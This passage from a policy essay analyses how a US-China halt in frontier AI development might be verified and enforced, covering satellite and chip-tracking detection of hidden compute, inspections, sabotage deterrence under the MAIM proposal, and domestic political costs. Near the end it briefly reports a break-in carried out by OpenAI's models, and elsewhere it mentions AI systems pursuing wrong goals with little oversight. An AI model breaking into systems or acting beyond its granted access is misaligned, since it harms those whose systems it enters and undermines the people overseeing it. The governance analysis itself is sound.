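Idle chips and invited inspectors could show China that particular American sites had stopped work, but China would still want to know whether the project had other sites and what the chips left running for safety research were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into the same two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state does no undeclared computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. A state that cheats will exploit whichever job the inspectors do worse, so a monitoring system is only about as good as the weaker of the two.

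### What there is to check

A large training run is the easiest violation of a halt to notice, because it keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for months, and they need a lot of power and cooling.

Internal use of a strong model is harder to spot than its training, because running each copy takes far fewer chips. A state that wanted thousands of copies working on its next model would still need a large site, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding that than of finding a small team with a few copies.

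Research that improves algorithms leaves the fewest traces, since it consists mostly of ideas, code and small experiments. A halt as defined here does not forbid it, but a rival would still care about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors stopping the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would restrict such research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A state that secretly kept up this pace through a six-month halt could then train the same model with less than 60% of the computing needed before the halt.

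### Looking for sites from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of computing power. These sites stand out because they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are very unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In the one public test behind the 10-megawatt figure, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it.

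Rivals can already monitor each other by satellite without permission. A state can try to avoid detection by dividing its chips among small buildings or putting them in a factory that already has heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can.

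Rivals could also use electricity records to look for each other's data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and large cold stores also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Each country's power companies would have to cooperate, and a site with its own generators might not appear in their records.

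Counting chips is more promising than looking for buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could follow each new chip to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. China makes some of its own chips, though, so it would have to open its plants to inspectors too.

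Chips already sold are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI that cover 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but only 15% of the total to a specific building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need only 1% of those.

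### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a site with 10,000 of them running at 40% of that rate could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per chip, which gives about 10 megawatts. On either figure, the site is close to the size at which satellite detection begins to fail.

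A leading developer uses much more computing than the hidden site would. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A hundred thousand H100s would do 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, ten times as many as the hidden site, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the hidden site would need about two years to make up a tenfold gap. But a cheating state would still have its best model from before the halt, and could use the hidden chips to train that model further or use it for research.

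The MIRI draft sets far lower limits. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, the draft also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations. The hidden site would pass the 10^23 limit in about seven hours and the 10^24 limit in three days. The draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

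| Hidden H100s | Power at 1.4 kW per chip | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What someone outside might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | A very large data center |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hotel |
| 100 | 140 kW | 290 days | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | Nothing unusual |

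The 16-chip limit fits the training limit well, because 16 chips would take five years to exceed the training limit. But a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably miss that site. Enforcing the draft would therefore depend mostly on chip records, inspectors and informants.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also planned for a halt that might last decades. They want it to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because inspectors would then have to control how states run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures.

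A state project's safety gate may well trigger after that point. For a halt of a few months, states could perhaps accept a higher limit on training, but they would need much stricter checks on internal use than the draft provides.

### Checking the known sites

The surest way to check a known site is to switch it off and keep watching it. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better tools would later allow them to reopen. David claims no expertise, but specialists Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could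 do so after five years of serious effort.

If a state project kept a fifth of its chips running for safety research, inspectors could seal the rest and concentrate on that fifth.

Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, compare the total with sales records and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. States could start inspections fairly quickly once they had agreed on terms. But inspectors cannot tell by looking what a chip is computing, and a host with enough warning could move chips out before the inspectors arrived.

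**On-chip records.** A chip could also record its own work. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a log of every program the chip ran. Some also have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. In principle, such features would give inspectors more information than any other method. However, Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and states would also have to trust each other's suppliers. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure what an American design was really reporting. Chips with new features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply.

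*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding some of these problems by placing a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, which states could later change without replacing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofitting existing chips and building the system into new ones. Retrofits would be quicker, but Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Those versions are therefore a poor basis for a halt that might begin next year.

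**Network taps and limits.** Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A device on the cables could copy this traffic for inspectors to compare with the work the site declared. States could also cap the speed of connections between small groups of chips, which would make large training runs very slow but still let each group run a finished model. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken such a cap. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over many distant sites will lose little efficiency.

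A speed cap alone would also not stop internal use, because it still allows models to run. Inspectors would need to know which model was running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world to give inspectors raw evidence of what went in and out. The method does not address hidden sites.

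**Re-running declared work.** Inspectors could repeat random samples of the work a site says it has done. The site first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about its records but lets inspectors detect any later change to them. Inspectors then choose segments at random, the site supplies the data, and a trusted computer repeats the calculations and checks that the results match. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment.

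A cheating project can avoid those checks by leaving secret work out of its records. Power meters and other sensors could reveal that a site's chips were doing more than it had declared, but they would give only a rough estimate. If inspectors could estimate total computing to within 5%, a site with 100,000 chips might hide the work of 5,000. A project that kept only 20,000 chips running for safety research could still hide the work of 1,000, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in a month.

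Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such off-chip devices within several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Current work supports the cautious view. The hardware company Amodo describes its pilot system for re-running work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system covers a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that team publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo wants to persuade governments to support the field, but even by its own account, nobody has shown that these tools would work across a site with tens of thousands of chips and a hostile owner.

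### Asking the people who would know

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need little new technology. The other three layers are on-chip features, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Each layer is meant to be sufficient by itself, so a cheater who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

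People are also the best source of information about algorithm research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would ban, which is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when some disappear from public view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests scanning people's requests to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. Checks on known chips and better scanning would both miss experiments at a secret data center.

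The usefulness of informants depends almost entirely on their loyalties. Suppose a hidden site has 200 employees and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 87%. If the state selects and watches its staff carefully enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. The state could also keep most of the staff from knowing about the secret work, as at Vector, and replace people who might talk with models that do research.

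### When inspection reveals too much

Even when a state complies with an agreement, inspections can reveal information that helps its rival. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets the rival be sure the state is complying without showing the rival how to defeat it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI, where the records that would prove a halt could also reveal how a project trains its models.

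Daley argues that better technology may not resolve disputes over inspection, because AI tools that help inspectors find violations in a site's records also help them infer secrets. The host then has reason to hand over less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country can use that doubt to demand more access. A similar dispute kept the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty from covering underground tests.

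Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors need close access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widespread, that access exposes a great deal besides the forbidden activity. Advanced AI is difficult on both counts, because the same chips can serve a bank, a weapons laboratory and an AGI project.

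A state project could make it easier to show that it had stopped by keeping its chips in separate buildings, away from other sensitive equipment. Harack and colleagues advise states to do this so that later inspections do not expose military secrets. They also propose a neutral data center that both governments would build and guard together. Each site would send cryptographic commitments to the other side, then send the encrypted data itself to the neutral center. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

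If this worked, China could learn that an American site had followed the rules without learning how its models worked. Both governments would first have to trust the building, its computers and the equipment that produced the commitments. Joint development could help. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries might develop verification methods that both would trust, but they say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

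A neutral data center also helps only with sites that a state has declared. To look for hidden ones, inspectors may need to enter any building with suspicious cooling or power use, including those on military bases, and encryption cannot conceal what they see there.

### How quickly cheating must be found

Supporters of verification hope that mutual monitoring would make the risk of halting acceptable, because an honest state could resume before a cheating rival overtook it. That depends on the size of the honest state's lead, how fast the rival can work in secret, and how long the honest state takes to respond.

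Suppose the American project is eight months ahead, wants to keep three months of that lead, and needs one month to confirm a violation and restart. If the rival secretly works at a fraction *s* of its normal pace, the project must discover this within (8 − 3)/*s* − 1 months. The table also gives the deadline for a six-month lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need about that long to catch up if the United States paused alone. The last column assumes the chance of discovery is the same every month.

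| Rival's secret pace | Deadline with an 8-month lead | Deadline with a 6-month lead | Monthly chance of discovery needed to be 95% sure of meeting the 8-month-lead deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4 months | 2 months | 53% |
| Half speed | 9 months | 5 months | 28% |
| Quarter speed | 19 months | 11 months | 15% |

A rival with only a small hidden site would probably work well below full speed, which would give monitors more time to find it. This is a good reason to close the large known sites even if some small ones escape notice. But no state has yet searched for hidden AI sites under an agreement, so nobody knows how likely monitors would be to find one in a given month.

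The American project has much less time to discover cheating if AI speeds up the rival's secret work. Suppose the rival starts at quarter speed, and after three months its models triple that pace. The project then has less than eight months, instead of 19. If the rival has stolen the leader's model, the project has no usable lead, and even immediate discovery comes too late to protect its reserve.

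The one-month response time may be optimistic too. Evidence of cheating, such as an unexplained power load or a missing batch of chips, would often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more access or a temporary shutdown. These steps are sensible, but a rival could use each one to delay. Daley's example agreement would define in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are, which would avoid some of this delay.

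Monitoring can also deter cheating even if it isn't certain to catch it. In the worked example, keeping a reciprocal halt was worth 0.418 to the rival. Suppose that cheating undetected would raise the rival's chance of finishing first from 20% to 60% and leave its risk of catastrophe at 30%, an outcome worth 0.534. If the United States caught the cheating early, both sides would resume racing on the original terms, which would be worth 0.332 to the rival. The rival would then do better by cheating only if the chance of early discovery was below about 57%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that imperfect verification could be enough, although a rival that expected to gain more from winning would need a stronger deterrent.

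These calculations favor the side that is ahead. If China honestly stopped while the United States kept working at half speed for six months, an eight-month American lead would become 11 months. Without a lead to absorb such cheating, China would reasonably ask for faster detection or more access than it offered in return. A country that expected its small lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last.

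A state that resumes its own work and catches up can avoid losing the race, but this would not protect it if the rival's hidden project lost control of its model. To prevent that, monitors would have to find the site before the rival trained or ran the dangerous model, however large the honest side's lead was.

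## Whether threats of mutual sabotage would protect a halt

If monitors found a hidden Chinese site during a reciprocal halt, the United States could resume its own training, but the site would still be running. The United States might instead threaten to disable it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. MAIM is mainly meant to restrain states that are still developing AI, but the same threat could help enforce a halt.

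### How MAIM is meant to work

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. A rival that loses control may harm everyone, while one that keeps control could develop new weapons faster than other states could respond, and perhaps find a way around their nuclear deterrents.

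Promises of good behavior would not remove this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close. People would also have little oversight of what the systems built, so even allies would have reason to object.

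A state that feared such a bid would begin with espionage, which governments already conduct. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the further steps in the proposal: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

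Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on as much of this as possible in advance. Each government would explain which kinds of project it would not tolerate and how it might respond, and they would keep discussing those limits as the technology changed. They would open their projects to some inspection and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival could no longer sabotage them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that supporters of MAIM might build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

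The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, however, the attack comes before the target has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They hope it can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

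### What the threat could do for a halt

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could both detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. Verification would help with detection, and sabotage might keep violations from succeeding.

The sabotage would only have to slow the rival enough to preserve the lead the halting project wants to keep. In the running example, the American project is eight months ahead and wants to keep three months in reserve. If it halts for six months while China works at full speed, its lead falls to two months. If sabotage sets China back three months, the lead is five months when the project resumes. A six-week halt would leave a lead of about six and a half months without any sabotage. In a two-year halt, sabotage would have to set China back 19 months to preserve the reserve, which is close to stopping its program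 altogether.

Halting also gives a rival less reason to attack, since the state is no longer making an imminent bid for superintelligence. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. Racing ahead while sabotaging the United States would likely provoke retaliation. He also suggests that a US government that gave way could attribute the slowdown to its own safety worries. That explanation would be true if a safety gate had just triggered.

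But the halted state has to stay able to carry out its threat. It needs spies, skilled operators and access to the rival's networks, and it can lose that access whenever the rival repairs a flaw or replaces equipment. AI makes this harder because the halt stops the American project from using more capable models internally, while a rival that keeps going can use its newest models to defend its sites. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates a warning from an earlier critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. The halted state's threat is therefore likely to weaken the longer a violation continues.

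The United States could let its military cyber units keep using the strongest models. That would preserve the threat of sabotage, but China would see America using its best AI to prepare attacks while claiming to have stopped.

MAIM also requires each state to leave its own project open to attack, which conflicts with protecting the model weights. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker security would let rivals see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. But a spy who can check whether training has stopped may also be able to copy the model. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues more generally that a state cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He adds that vulnerability reassures rivals only if they believe they could do enough damage to deter misbehavior.

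### How likely sabotage must be to succeed

A simple condition shows when the threat should deter. G is what a rival gains by pressing on, compared with halting, if nobody stops it. C is what it loses, again compared with halting, if sabotage succeeds. The probability that sabotage succeeds is q. The rival's expected gain from pressing on is then:

(1 − q)G − qC

The threat deters when this is below zero, which means that:

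q > G/(G + C)

If G is 10 and C is 2, the chance that sabotage succeeds, q, must exceed 83% to deter the rival. Sabotage succeeds only if the halted state detects the work, has an effective attack and is willing to launch it. If the probabilities of these are 70%, 70% and 60%, q is only 29%, and the rival's expected gain from pressing on is still about 6.5. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 94% for q to reach 83%.

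| Gain from pressing on (G) | Cost if sabotage succeeds (C) | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 24 | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 29% |

It would be hard to make a threat with a 29% chance of success effective. With these illustrative numbers, the cost to the rival would have to rise from 2 to about 24, or its gain would have to fall from 10 to about 0.8. MIRI expects that a threat strong enough to deter would have to extend beyond the AI project to other things the rival values, which would make escalation more likely.

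Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in a March 2025 RAND commentary (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja) that a state would lose essentially as much by halting as it would from a successful attack, because it would lose its program either way. This amounts to setting C close to zero. If they are right, the threat would deter only if sabotage were almost certain to succeed. The objection is strong against threats that demand a permanent stop, but weaker against those that demand a bounded or reciprocal halt, because a state that complies keeps its chips, staff and models and can start again.

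Repeated attacks could raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance, the chance that at least one of six succeeded would be 88%. But the attempts are probably not independent, because a government unwilling to attack in March will probably still be unwilling in April. If there is a 60% chance that it is willing at all, q cannot rise above 0.6 however many attempts it could make.

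The same beliefs can raise both a rival's gain from cheating and the halted state's willingness to attack. If both governments shared James Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would still protect them from a rival with AGI, the rival would gain less by cheating, but the halted state would also have less reason to attack. If both thought superintelligence would decide everything, the threat of attack would be more believable, but the rival would also expect to gain more by cheating. Sabotage threats therefore deter best when the halted state fears the technology more than its rival wants it.

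There is little sign so far that either government is willing to carry out such attacks. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition without a sudden moment of defeat. MIRI asks why there are no visible threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Covert sabotage could have gone unnoticed, but a threat must be visible to its target to deter it.

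Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and they concern a race in which nobody has agreed to stop.

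Sabotage looks more useful as an addition to a verified halt. In the worked example, the rival was better off keeping a reciprocal halt only if cheating carried at least about a 57% chance of early discovery. That figure comes from the same formula, with G at 0.116 and C at 0.086. C was small because discovery only restarted the race. If the United States also disabled the hidden site and cut the rival's chance of finishing first from 20% to 5%, C would rise to 0.155 and the threshold would fall to about 43%.

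### Setting a red line

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* compares MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. In a nuclear standoff, each side can detect an incoming launch and knows that launching would bring retaliation. AI progress has no equivalent event. A state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and it may do some of the work in concealed or scattered data centers. A rival that knows about a model may still misjudge what it can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

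MIRI accepts that states need a red line, but thinks one drawn at fully automated AI research would come too late. A state might need very little time to get from permitted work, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive weapon. It might also approach the line without aiming for it, because a model that improves at programming will probably also improve at AI research. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge how close a rival is to the line, when even developers struggle to predict a model's abilities and can add to them after training.

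MIRI also argues that part of the case for MAIM is circular. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would therefore put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

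Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If discussion fails to make a limit clear, the first mild attack can show the rival that it has crossed one.

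The blackout example supports ambiguity about how much damage is too much. It applies less well to AI research, because everyone can recognize a blackout, while two governments may honestly disagree about whether an experiment is a step toward superintelligence.

An agreed halt would solve part of this problem. If both governments have declared their sites and promised to stop, a large undeclared training site is a violation, whatever its model can do. This is close to the earlier red line that MIRI wants. The agreement could also provide for inspections, so neither government would have to use threats to get them. Violations would still be hard to identify at declared sites where safety research continued, so closer inspection would suit those sites better than threats of sabotage.

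### Retaliation and uncertain blame

An attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders who believed this might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack on a data center would be even more dangerous. The attacker might hope to stay hidden, but the victim might then blame the wrong state, because AI could help one country imitate another's methods.

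Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not rely on attribution or on retaliation after an attack. A government that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back even if it never learns who would be responsible. They are right about deterrence, but their argument fits poorly with their plan to use early attacks as messages. The victim of an anonymous attack doesn't learn which limit it has crossed or what it must do to prevent the next one. It may even mistake the attack for an ordinary technical failure.

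Mueller notes that attacks small or subtle enough to deny may have smaller effects. For deterrence, this means that the attacks a government is more willing to launch may be less likely to succeed.

A halted leader that sabotages its rival also risks retaliation against its own project. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might accept an exchange of attacks if the leader would lose more. Most of a halted project's training chips are idle, so losing some would do little harm at first. But the damage could delay the project's return to the race and disrupt the safety research it had halted to do.

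### How much sabotage can achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a determined state. Developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. According to Mazarr, the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

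MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act out an AI race. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but continued. The essay reports that espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any game observed. A few games cannot show what real attacks would achieve, since the organizers decide how much damage an attack does. They are better evidence that people in these roles readily turn to sabotage.

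Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects more fragile than this. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project could protect itself against some of this, but only by spending time and money it would otherwise spend on research.

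Both sides could be right, because a country may be unable to stop its rival's AI program permanently but still able to delay it by several months, which may be enough to protect a bounded halt. Sabotage also seems better suited to a small secret violation than to an open one. A hidden site with 10,000 chips is a single target once monitors have found it. If China instead announced that it was reopening all its large data centers, the United States would face the problem Mazarr describes.

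### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first, on evidence that may be ambiguous. He and his RAND colleagues feared that each side would grow increasingly paranoid about the other, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

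Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison as a test of their proposal, pointing out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its theoretical conditions never held perfectly. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If states would be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence anyway, an agreed escalation ladder and regular talks should make those attacks less sudden.

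That is a good defense of MAIM in an open race, where the alternative may be unplanned attacks. It is less persuasive while both sides are keeping a halt. Neither is then close to a new breakthrough, so the threat of sabotage could increase a danger that the halt had reduced. The Iranian example is also limited, because China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

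The most relevant formal study is *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest game, both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes increases competition and instability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

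The routine sabotage in Root's simplest game and in the exercises MIRI describes would undermine a halt, because a threat gives a rival reason to stop only if stopping protects it from attack. If G and C are both 2, sabotage normally needs a 50% chance of success to deter. If the rival thinks it has a 30% chance of suffering the same damage even while it complies, the required chance rises to 65%.

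The leading side may find it hard to limit its attacks to cases where the rival breaks an agreement. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. An American project that wanted more time for safety work could have a similar motive to sabotage China, even if China had never agreed to stop. Greenblatt's more ambitious safety plans allow for using sabotage to gain time. China would then have good reason to see the halt as part of an attack.

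Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI, and make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient to attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and explicitly do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. Neither plan is designed to support a halt, but a country that can withstand a rival's new capabilities has less to fear from falling behind if it halts, and the rival has less to gain by cheating. A promise not to attack could make an exception for sites that both sides had agreed would violate a halt.

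### When a halt could become a crisis

Threats of sabotage are most likely to protect a halt if the two governments agree on what counts as a violation before either suspects one. The accused state should have a fixed time to explain the evidence and admit inspectors. Any attack that follows should affect only the forbidden site, so that the accused state does not mistake it for the start of a war. The state making the threat would also need a large enough lead over its rival to wait for the inspectors' findings.

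A unilateral halt announced without this preparation could look hostile to Beijing. The United States would have just revealed that it had a model dangerous enough to trigger a safety gate. It might tighten security around the model, bring in outside researchers, and keep a fifth of the project's chips running. If it used thousands of AI systems to speed up the safety work, as the Plan C roadmap suggests, Chinese intelligence could mistake this for the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter. They also argue that a state confirms its hostile intentions when it hardens its project and refuses transparency, but a halted project might do both only to prevent theft.

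A warning that the halt was cover for a hidden site could easily be false. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see a 10% chance that the United States is cheating. Their monitoring has a 70% chance of producing a warning if there is a hidden site and a 10% chance if there is not. After one warning, the chance of cheating is only about 44%, so an immediate attack would more likely than not punish a country that had kept its word. A second, independent warning would raise the chance to about 84%.

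China would be wise to wait for the second warning, but it might attack after the first if it believed that a hidden project could triple its pace within weeks. The United States would know this and might prepare to strike first or move its equipment, and China could interpret either as further evidence of cheating. Inspectors who could visit the suspected site within days would do more to prevent such a crisis than a larger capacity for sabotage.

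Even a halt that both sides had kept could become dangerous as it ended. If the American project had solved its safety problem, it might be about to resume with a model it could trust to automate AI research. Chinese leaders who had tolerated the stopped project might see this as their last chance to prevent an American breakthrough. Three months' notice, the period for withdrawing from the 1963 test ban treaty, would give China time to examine the safety case and negotiate what came next, but also time to prepare an attack.

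## Political costs at home for a leader who orders a halt

Even if the safety board, the inspectors and Beijing all accepted a halt, the president would have to defend it at home. In the worked example, a short bounded halt was worth 0.728 to State A and continuing was worth 0.682, a difference of 0.046. A president who expected a personal political loss larger than that, on the same scale, would continue even while agreeing that halting was better for the country.

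A halt may look like weakness toward China, and it would break any promise the president has made to win the race. Investors and workers in the AI industry could lose money. If China then released a better system, many people would blame the halt whether or not it was the cause. Share prices could fall and critics could accuse the president of weakness within hours, while blame for falling behind would build up over months and might go to the next president.

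Nobody would see the disaster that a halt had prevented. Suppose a halt cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Out of 100 presidents who ordered such a halt, 95 on average would see no catastrophe. Fifteen of them would have prevented one, but none could prove it, because the other 80 would have had the same outcome without halting. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation.

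A near miss can make the danger easier to see. Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the July break-in by his company's models the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But a safety gate is supposed to stop the project before an incident that dramatic happens.

### How people judge a leader who backs down

Political scientists use the term audience cost for the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of it, using survey experiments. Americans read about a country invading its neighbor, and the president either stayed out or threatened to send troops and then did not. Approval was about 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after staying out, and it fell further the more the president had escalated before backing down.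 A president who had spent years promising to beat China would therefore probably lose more support by ordering a halt than one who had promised only to build AGI safely.

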